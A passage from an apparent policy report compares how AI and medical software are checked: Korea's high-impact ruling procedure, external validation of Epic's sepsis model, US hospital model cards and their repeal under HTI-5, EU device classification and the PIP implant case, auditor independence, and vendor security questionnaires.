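The procedure helps less when information is missing. If the operator's description of a system is wrong, an official who sees nothing else will probably repeat the error. A deployer that asks about a bought tool may not know whether it infers personal traits, and the ministry would have to get the answer from the vendor. The operators that ask are also probably the careful ones. A company that prefers not to know, or that suspects the tool is covered, is better off relying on its own judgement and not asking.

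The ministry does not appear to have published how many operators have used the procedure or what answers they received. Demand has probably been low, because the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Park (2026) reports that the fines can reach 30 million won (roughly US$20,000).

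An operator that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact therefore risks very little until at least January 2027, and meanwhile it avoids duties such as giving people a meaningful explanation of the system's results. Even after that, a company with large revenues may be willing to risk the fine, although the ministry can also order it to correct the violation. For a cautious operator, the value of asking the ministry whether its system is high-impact depends largely on whether a "no" will protect it in a later investigation. The ministry's answer could also be useful outside Korea. An employer in Denver or New York could ask a vendor that also sells in Seoul whether the ministry has assessed its tool, and what the vendor told the ministry.

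## Hospitals: vendor performance claims compared with local tests

South Korea's ministry can tell an operator whether its AI is high-impact, but not whether the product is as accurate as the vendor reports. US hospitals can check this more easily than most buyers because they record what happens to each patient afterwards. A hospital can compare a model's warnings with which patients fell ill, whereas an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

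### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software used by many US hospitals. One of its models estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning before doctors suspect sepsis is valuable. The model recalculates a score every 15 minutes from the patient's record, and the hospital chooses which score triggers an alert to staff. Epic developed the model with data on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

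Epic's documentation reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks such pairs correctly has an AUC of 1. At 0.80, the model ranks four pairs in five correctly.

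Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Across 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, they measured an AUC of 0.63, so the model ranked fewer than two pairs in three correctly. They also counted what would happen if staff got an alert at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended:

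| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were for patients without sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases it caught. It flagged only 183 cases, 7% of all sepsis cases, that doctors had not treated in time.

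Patients without an alert had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients, so the absence of an alert was little reason for a nurse to feel reassured.

### Why the figures differed

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured slightly different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians began treating it. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria from US public health and Medicare definitions, and counted only scores from before patients met those criteria.

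Timing explains much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after patients met the criteria, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors have often begun to suspect sepsis and ordered tests or antibiotics. The model uses those orders from the patient's record, so part of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own judgment.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem with data on about 77,000 patients who stayed at the same health system between 2018 and 2020. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model, the patients and the hospital were the same each time. A vendor could truthfully report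 any of the three figures, and a buyer who saw "AUC 0.87" without the timing would learn almost nothing about how well the model gives early warning.

The model's accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested it at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. It did worse at hospitals that had more sepsis and treated more patients with cancer or several illnesses. Michigan's 0.63 is better evidence than Epic's figures because Epic did not produce it, but a test at one hospital is a limited guide to the model's performance at another, even in the same network.

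Epic replied that the Michigan study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. This is a fair point about the alerts, since a hospital with too many false alarms can raise the threshold. But it does not explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. Choosing a different threshold does not change the AUC, so improving it would require changing the model.

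The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts and making the score depend less on doctors' antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data. These changes address the main criticisms and make studies of the original model weak evidence about the current one. They also make any single performance figure in Epic's documents less informative, because hospitals that train the model on their own data end up with slightly different models.

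### Where accuracy affects the tier

Under the EU AI Act, the sepsis model would be in the same risk tier whether its AUC was 0.63 or 0.83. Accuracy matters more where an organisation judges the risk itself. Under the NIST framework, a hospital could reasonably decide that a model with an AUC of 0.80 is within its risk tolerance and one with 0.63 is not. In Canada, a federal department has to answer questions about bias that count towards its score. In both cases, an optimistic vendor figure can lower the assessed risk even if nobody misdescribes the product.

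### How many hospitals test what they buy

In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Nearly all of these hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks, but billing was the fastest-growing use, up from 36% to 61%.

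In the brief's headline figures, 82% of hospitals that use predictive AI test it for accuracy and 74% test it for bias. These figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The shares that tested all or most of their models are lower, at 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023.

The hospitals that test least are those outside any larger group. The table gives the share of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 that had checked all or most of their models on their own or their health system's data:

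| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Very small and remote ("critical access") | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading record-system vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other record-system vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

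The difference between customers of the leading vendor and the rest is harder to interpret, because that vendor may make local testing easier or its customers may be larger and richer. Independent hospitals use predictive AI much less (37%, against 86% of hospitals in larger systems), so fewer patients are exposed to untested models than the table might suggest. But the independents that do use it rely most on what the vendor tells them.

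Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of those invited responded in 2024. The survey asked whether anyone had evaluated the models using the hospital's or its health system's data, so a "yes" could refer to a test at a sister hospital or one that the vendor ran. Lyons and colleagues' study of nine hospitals shows why a sister hospital's result may not carry over. The survey also did not ask what the tests found or whether a hospital switched off a model because of them.

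In 2024, 15% of hospitals chose "don't know" when asked whether their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% did when asked about bias. When the person who knows most about a hospital's computer systems can't say whether its models have been tested for bias, the people who approve purchases are unlikely to have seen a result.

### A duty to disclose 31 facts

The US government tried to give hospitals better information from vendors through its certification programme for record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs the programme. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals outside the federal government use certified software, so the programme's conditions affect most of the market.

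The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes" about it. ONC later called these disclosures "model cards". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI in health care, the attributes included who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer had validated it. Developers also had to practise risk management for these tools. ONC's timeline (2023) gives 1 January 2025 as the starting date.

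The cards had to be in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach them on screen by clicking through or following a link. The cards also had to cover out-of-scope uses, which a buyer needs to know about if it has its own plans for the system.

HTI-1 avoided the AI Act's central problem, that a vendor can escape most documentation duties by labelling its system "not high-risk". DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the rule's definition of a predictive tool did not depend on risk level or intended use. The definition covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A developer could not avoid writing a card by describing its tool as low-risk or as mere support for a doctor.

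But the duty applied only to developers of certified software, not to every company that sells AI to hospitals. In 2024, 52% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had models from a third party, according to Chang and colleagues. A hospital comparing two tools for the same task could therefore have a card for only one.

### What a card can and cannot reveal

A card would have helped a hospital ask Epic better questions about the sepsis model, such as how Epic defined sepsis and which patients it had tested the model on. The card could not have included Michigan's result, because nobody had run that test yet.

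A document can sometimes reveal more than a test. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the removal of the cards, describes a 2019 study in *Science* of a model that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The model measured patients' medical need by their past costs. Less is spent on Black patients because they often have less access to care, so the model underestimated how ill they were.

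A hospital that checked only how well the model predicted costs could have found nothing wrong. If the card had stated that the output was an estimate of costs, an alert reader could have seen the problem without any data. The vendor knew what its model predicted and could have disclosed it without exposing any trade secret worth protecting.

In a third example in the California letter, the harm depended mostly on how the deployer used the system. The University of California San Francisco reported bias in an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. If clinics had used the same predictions to offer transport or a reminder call, the patients predicted to miss appointments might have benefited. No vendor document could have shown which use the clinics would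 choose.

### Did anyone open the cards?

ONC proposed abolishing the model cards in December 2025, less than a year after they became mandatory. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes plans to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the seven covers predictive tools, and its revision would "fully remove" the card requirements.

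The California letter sets out the four reasons ONC gave:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened or edited one.
- The savings and other benefits that ONC had predicted had not appeared, and no published research showed that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate AI.
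- Other technology companies selling similar tools did not have the same duty, which developers of certified software called unacceptable.
- Removing the burden would promote innovation.

The lack of evidence that anyone opened the cards, which ONC relied on, is weaker support than it sounds. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often hospital staff opened them, so there was no evidence that they were ignored either. The regulated companies that developed the record software were best placed to supply that count, but they wanted the duty removed. Users reached the cards through their software, so they could probably have counted the clicks.

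It was probably too early for research on whether the cards improved testing. Hospitals reported testing more of their models in 2024 than in 2023, but the duty began only in 2025, so the increase does not show that cards work. Researchers could have used a later round of the same survey to ask hospitals whether they used the cards, and to compare tools that came with a card to third-party tools that did not.

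The California Department of Justice argues that hospitals do want this information. In August 2022 it began an inquiry into how they deal with racial and ethnic bias in the commercial tools they buy. Many told it that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that trade secrecy hid important details. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether the change reduced bias. The letter does not give the number of hospitals asked or the number that gave these answers. The inquiry provides good evidence of the problem that cards were meant to solve, but little evidence of whether they solved it, because it opened before HTI-1 existed.

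The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Thirty-six health systems have tried the coalition's version of the cards. In its March 2025 survey of members, about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But people who join such a group are likely to value transparency, and people who call information important may not read it. In the company study of AI Act classification, employees rated a link to an expert highly, but few clicked on it.

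According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters made the better argument that the cards' main readers were the people who govern, buy and check AI for a hospital, not the doctor treating a patient. In 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. Such a committee might read a card only once, before the purchase, so even a perfect count of clicks during patient care would miss most of the cards' benefit.

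Still, ONC was right that the coverage was uneven. A duty that applies to record-system developers but not to their competitors raises costs for only one group of sellers, and it leaves hospitals without cards for many of the tools they use. ONC could not easily have extended the duty to those competitors, because the certification programme covers only companies that seek certification. Abolishing the cards treats vendors equally, but hospitals lose the information the cards provided.

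### The final rule

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removes 14 of the 60 criteria and revises seven. That is 20 fewer removals than ONC had proposed, but the rule still ends the model card requirement on 28 December 2026, although a large majority of commenters opposed its removal.

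The change also ends the duty to manage risks. Developers no longer have to keep the cards up to date or face certification audits of how they monitor model drift, the loss of accuracy that can follow when patients or clinical practice change (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The expected $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

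The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that sell record systems, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the cards. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. But many decision tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

The anti-discrimination rules in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, require hospitals and other health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. California warned that this would become much harder without the cards. From late December, federal certification will no longer require developers to disclose what goes into a tool, but hospitals will still have to find out. Colorado's new law largely exempts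 hospitals, so it will not fill the gap there.

### What hospitals can still ask for and test

Hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require an updated card with every new version of a model, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Developers of certified software should already have written cards for their existing tools, so they would have little reason to refuse.

The hospitals that most need such a clause are the least likely to get one. An independent hospital with a few dozen beds has little bargaining power over the company that runs its record system, and changing systems is expensive. Under the federal duty, it received the same card as a large university hospital. It can ask for a copy of what the vendor gives larger customers but has no right to one.

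More hospitals could run a rough local test than the survey suggests. A hospital can run a sepsis model for some months with its alerts turned off, then count how many patients with sepsis had a high score before a doctor ordered treatment. Staff have to fix the definition of sepsis and the cut-off time before they see the results, because Kamran and colleagues' figures show how much these choices affect them.

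Suppose the model really catches 33% of sepsis cases, as in Michigan. A hospital with 140 cases in the test period would measure between about 25% and 41%, and one with 35 cases would measure between about 17% and 49%. Either range is precise enough to show that the model misses most cases, but the second is too wide for comparing two similar products. A check for bias needs many more patients because the hospital has to split the cases into groups, so small hospitals would have to pool their data.

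After launch, a hospital can record how often staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. The software was not necessarily wrong each time, since a cautious design may deliberately pass doubtful cases to people, but the approval rate depended heavily on the reviewers. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained government records through a lawsuit. A hospital that records overrides can get the same information about its own tools directly.

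## Medical devices: makers choose the class, outside bodies check some of them

ONC argued for abolishing model cards partly on the grounds that medical device regulators should deal with the safety of algorithms. The EU's medical device rules show how that can work, and much of the AI Act follows them. The maker decides what its product is for, and that purpose largely determines its risk class. For every class but the lowest, an outside body examines the maker before the product goes on sale.

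The AI Act relies directly on the device classes. An AI product that is itself a medical device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if device law requires an outside assessment. A maker that puts its diagnostic software in too low a class can therefore avoid duties under both device law and the AI Act.

### Four classes

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has applied since May 2021. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise it, describes the four classes as depending on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks.

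| Class | Risk | Example | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Wheelchair | None for most devices |
| IIa | Low to medium | Hearing aid | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and reads the files of a few sample devices |
| IIb | Medium to high | Ventilator | As IIa, usually with a larger sample |
| III | High | Heart valve | A notified body audits the quality system and reads the file of each device |

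According to *Classification of medical devices*, a page by the Norwegian regulator DMP, the maker finds the class by comparing the device's intended purpose with 22 rules. For most class I devices, the maker then writes the technical documentation and declares that the device complies with the law. A notified body checks a class I device only if it is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument, and then checks only that aspect.

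Notified bodies only sample the files of devices in the middle classes, so a hospital that sees a certificate for a class IIa imaging tool can't be sure the body read the evidence for that tool. It may have read the file of a different product by the same maker. The European Commission wants to reduce the sampling further, so that one representative device could sometimes stand for a maker's entire portfolio. A hospital can ask the maker whether the product it is buying was ever in the sample, which is easy for the maker to answer.

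### Rule 11

Software has its own classification rule, Rule 11. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, quotes its main provision. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs and a change could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

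Suppose a company sells a sepsis warning like Epic's in the EU. Doctors use the score to decide whom to treat, and an untreated patient can die, so a literal reading of Rule 11 puts the software in class III. Without changing the software or its error rate, the company could argue for class IIb or IIa because nurses also watch the patient and the warning is only one of several signs.

Rule 11 leaves makers little room to claim class I, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz observes that virtually no medical software is in that class under the current wording. A maker that wants to avoid an outside assessment has a better chance arguing that its product is not a medical device at all, because device law does not cover software for general purposes or for lifestyle and wellbeing. An app that "helps you understand your mood" may therefore have no class, while one that screens for depression needs a notified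 body. A vendor makes a similar argument when it says its product falls outside Annex III of the AI Act.

### "Inform" or "drive"

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) contain a new Rule 11. It starts from the opposite end, with class I as the default for software whose output confers a clinical benefit. The class then rises with the seriousness of the patient's situation and with how much the output determines what doctors do:

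| Role of the output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than driving or informing care, such as making the diagnosis | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | Unclear |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | Unclear |

Under this rule, the sepsis warning would probably be class IIa if it "informs" care and class IIb if it "drives" care. A maker can choose between these verbs when it writes the instructions for use. In practice, the difference depends on whether the hospital has the alert add a line to a chart or requires a nurse to start a treatment protocol, and the maker may not know which the hospital will do.

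The choice is like the "support only" claim for the municipality's recruitment tool, except that it could lower a device's class by one step under the new Rule 11.

COCIR, an association of medical technology companies, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. Its members need to know in advance whether they will have to pay a notified body, though they might also be expected to like flexible wording.

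The law firm Covington thinks the new rule could put a broader range of software in class I, which would also reduce the amount of medical AI that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. The disagreement may come from the cells marked "unclear" in the table. The proposal puts output for a disease "in a non-serious situation" in class IIa. If that covers every kind of output, hardly any software is left for class I. If it covers only software that diagnoses or treats the patient, much of the software that only informs care for minor conditions needs no outside check.

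Two specialists who have the whole text and no product to sell can therefore assign the same device to different classes, so a maker that chooses the more convenient reading is not necessarily being dishonest.

### When the maker and the notified body disagree

A notified body can refuse to go ahead if it thinks the maker has chosen too low a class. Under Article 51 of the current regulation, the authority of the country where the maker is based then decides the dispute. A maker may apply to only one notified body at a time for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient opinion.

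National authorities can also disagree with each other. They already consult on unclear cases through the Helsinki procedure. The European Commission proposes to write this procedure into law and let authorities ask expert panels for an opinion. Under the proposal, the authority that supervises a notified body would also act as an "ombudsperson" in disputes between that body and device makers.

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several member states want simpler procedures to avoid bottlenecks, and that some find the proposed dispute mechanism "challenging as currently envisaged".

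All of this applies only where a notified body is involved. If a maker wrongly puts its software in class I, no outside assessor reviews that choice. The AI Act and Canada's directive have the same gap.

### Measuring wrong classes

The error rate for class I software is hard to measure because nobody outside the company has to read the file before the sale. The evidence has to come from authorities that check afterwards. They tend to check where someone has complained, so the share of faults they find is a poor estimate for the whole market. A fair estimate would need a random sample.

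Researchers could use the EU's device database to estimate how often makers choose the wrong class. Under the European Commission's proposal, makers would have to enter each device's risk class, critical warnings, and the instructions for use, if any, or a link to them. Researchers could draw 200 class I software products at random, have two specialists classify each from its instructions, and count how often their class differs from the maker's. This would show how often the class is wrong based on the maker's own description, but it would miss software that does more than its instructions state.

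Many devices certified under the older EU directives may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class and on certain conditions. The directives allowed far more software in class I, so a hospital can buy software that is lawfully sold as class I but that Rule 11 would put in class IIa. The AI Act's grace period for older systems will have a similar effect. In both cases, a buyer has to ask which rules a label refers to.

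### What a certificate tells the buyer

A certificate shows that a notified body was satisfied with the maker's quality system and whatever files it read, but it doesn't give the buyer the evidence. Makers of class III and implantable devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. Makers of class IIa and most class IIb software have no such duty, and the European Commission proposes to limit it to devices whose files a notified body has to assess. To find out how accurate a certified imaging tool is, a hospital has to rely on the maker's own publications, any independent studies, and what it can obtain by asking.

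Two certificates may not be fully equivalent either. The Commission's evaluation of the regulation found that national authorities and notified bodies do not apply the requirements consistently enough. It also found that some clinical evidence was incomplete or unevenly assessed by notified bodies. It still concludes that the stricter rules have made devices safer and the system more transparent.

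A device maker must keep far more documentation than it publishes. Its technical file must include a clinical evaluation report, which describes the studies behind the device. A buyer has no general right to see the report but can ask for a summary, just as it can ask an AI vendor for its written assessment of a claimed exemption.

### The PIP breast implants

Outside assessment can fail even in the highest class. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in dozens of countries. It held approval for implants filled with medical silicone, but it filled many of them with a cheaper, undeclared industrial gel. Breast implants were in class III for much of this time. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, as its notified body in 1997.

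The facts appear in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2017. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and had announced every visit. It reviewed PIP's quality system and design documents but never examined its business records or tested an implant.

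PIP's staff knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, because PIP had not bought enough approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. The fraud instead came to light in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants and French inspectors went to the factory and found the industrial gel. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

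Like a buyer rereading a vendor's papers, TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's own documents. Its reviewers were experts with a legal mandate, but the documents described an implant that PIP was not making.

The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In France, however, the highest civil court overturned a ruling in 2018 that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

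### Rules written after PIP, and the plan to relax them

The 2017 regulation closed the gaps the case had exposed. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to makers at least once every five years. For class III devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities of those materials a company has made or bought with the number of finished devices. That comparison is similar to the one Schmitt said would have exposed PIP.

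The European Commission's proposal keeps the comparison of quantities for class III devices, except those counted as well-established technology. But it would limit unannounced or short-notice visits to cases where safety data raise concerns or an authority asks for a visit. Regular audits could happen every two years instead of every year if nothing has gone wrong, and some could be remote. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, but notified bodies would review them periodically.

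There is a reasonable case for checking more where there are signs of trouble. Audits are expensive, most makers are not frauds, and the Commission reports that some have withdrawn useful devices because of the cost. It estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. But a visit prompted by a warning cannot be the first sign of a problem. PIP's paperwork gave little cause for concern for ten years, and the warning came from patients whose implants had burst. For unannounced visits, the proposal would largely return to the standard that the Court of Justice applied to PIP's inspectors.

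The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, but it invited comments and received 427 valid submissions. About 60% came from companies and business associations, five from notified bodies, and one from a consumer organisation.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that keeps most of the original, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and in June the Council expected the whole Parliament to vote in early 2027. The member states agreed on their own position on 8 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from those checks, so it has a financial interest in keeping them. It proposes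 instead to reduce the effort and cost of testing for makers that have proved the quality of their products.

### Who should pay the checker

PIP was TÜV Rheinland's customer, but that does not prove that money influenced the reviews. TÜV Rheinland may simply have been deceived. A field experiment in India provides much better evidence about what happens when a company chooses and pays its own checker.

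The state of Gujarat requires polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these factories over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

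- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

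The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Random assignment may have removed the auditors' fear of losing a client, or the auditors may have responded mainly to the repeat measurements. A regulator that adopted only the central fund might get a much smaller effect.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than a risk class. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the readings, but a second assessor of a software file can disagree in good faith about whether an alert "drives" treatment. Repeat checks would work best on the factual parts of a classification, such as whether a hiring tool shows a score.

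The European Commission's device proposal deals with only part of this. It would let the Commission set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees, with reductions for small makers. That would limit price competition, but makers would still choose among the 51 bodies under the Medical Devices Regulation. Several governments told the Council that the fee reductions could threaten the finances of smaller bodies, and a body short of money has more reason to keep its customers happy.

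New York's bias audits of hiring tools have a similar weakness, since vendors may commission them. A buyer can copy the Gujarat design on a small scale by choosing the auditor itself, agreeing on the fee before anyone sees a result, adding the fee to the contract price if the vendor is to pay, and having someone repeat a few of the tests.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Device classes and AI risk tiers both depend on a statement of purpose that the maker writes. In both systems, the maker also judges the category first and pays more if it is higher. Device law requires an outside body to review everything above class I. Most of the AI Act's listed uses, including hiring, get no outside review, even after the vendor accepts the high-risk label.

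The classes are easier to apply in medicine than under the AI Act. Rule 11 ranks outcomes that doctors can recognise, from a minor problem to death. Annex III of the AI Act lists kinds of use and has no scale for how severely a system might harm someone. If a tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may lose a week's work or a career, and nobody can tell which from the tool's instructions.

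Harm to patients also leaves more traces. Makers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, though the European Commission wants to extend this to 30 days for less severe ones. Burst implants led inspectors to visit PIP. A biased shortlist produces no comparable event, because rejected applicants do not know one another's scores and the employer sees only the people it interviewed. Relaxing checks until signs of harm appear is therefore riskier for AI in hiring or benefits than for implants.

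Software changes more often than implants do. Each new implant should contain the material the notified body approved, and a laboratory can test whether it does. An AI tool can change with every update, including updates to another company's model inside it. RAPS reports that the Commission has adopted an American idea to handle this, the predetermined change control plan. The maker and the notified body would agree in advance on which changes the maker may make without asking. This suits a company that retrains its own model on new scans within fixed limits. It is harder to see how a maker could promise to stay within such limits when someone else controls the model, unless its contract lets it stay on one version.

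General-purpose systems fit the device rules least well. The rules cover only products with a medical purpose, and a general chat assistant has none unless its maker claims one, even if doctors regularly ask it about drug doses. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter about assistants that vendors promote for every kind of work.

The proposal would also move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. According to the Council's progress report, several governments support a single set of rules for medical AI, and some want powers to write AI requirements into the device rules. A maker of diagnostic software would then prepare one file instead of two overlapping ones. The hospital that buys the software would have to rely on device law alone for information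 about training data, bias or human oversight.

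## Software security: questionnaires, certificates and attestations

Most business software goes on sale without a notified body or any other outside assessor examining it. Companies that buy payroll systems or cloud storage have therefore worked out their own ways of rating suppliers' security, and they rely mainly on what the suppliers tell them. Many sort suppliers into risk tiers and ask the top tier for more evidence. They mostly use four documents:

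| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The supplier, answering the buyer's questions | The buyer, usually on paper | The supplier's security in general |
| SOC 2 report | The supplier describes its controls and an accounting firm gives an opinion | The accounting firm, which the supplier pays | Controls over data in a system that the supplier defines |
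| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The same body, usually with yearly audits | How the supplier manages information security, within a scope it chooses |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | The supplier, normally with an automatic tool | Usually nobody | The components of one product |

### Questionnaires that buyers doubt

Buyers were sending security questionnaires in the late 1990s. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025), they became much more common after 2005, when the organisation Shared Assessments published a standard version. The alliance now considers them a huge burden on sellers that takes time away from more useful security work.

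Buyers don't seem to trust vendors' questionnaire answers much. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute found that 85% of security professionals do not believe what vendors write in questionnaires, according to Security Magazine. UpGuard's *The Vendor Assurance Confidence Gap* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 15% of risk leaders had high confidence in the data behind their supplier-risk programmes. RiskRecon and UpGuard sell other ways to assess suppliers, so both gain if buyers distrust questionnaires. But the vague answers in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets give buyers good reason for doubt.

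RiskRecon's alternative is to rate a supplier from the outside, for example by scanning its websites and mail servers. ISACA's *Third-Party Risk Management* objects that many companies pay someone else to run those servers, and that the servers' settings have no bearing on the quality of a company's products.

### What an auditor's signature covers

A SOC 2 report is more reliable than a questionnaire because an accounting firm has examined the supplier's controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and includes the auditor's tests and any failures. The supplier chooses which system the report covers and whether it includes subjects beyond security, such as privacy. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is much less detailed and may cover only a single office or data centre.

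Neither document covers an AI buyer's questions about risk. A SOC 2 report from a vendor of hiring software can show that the vendor protects CVs from theft, but it won't normally show whether the software ranks applicants or treats them fairly.

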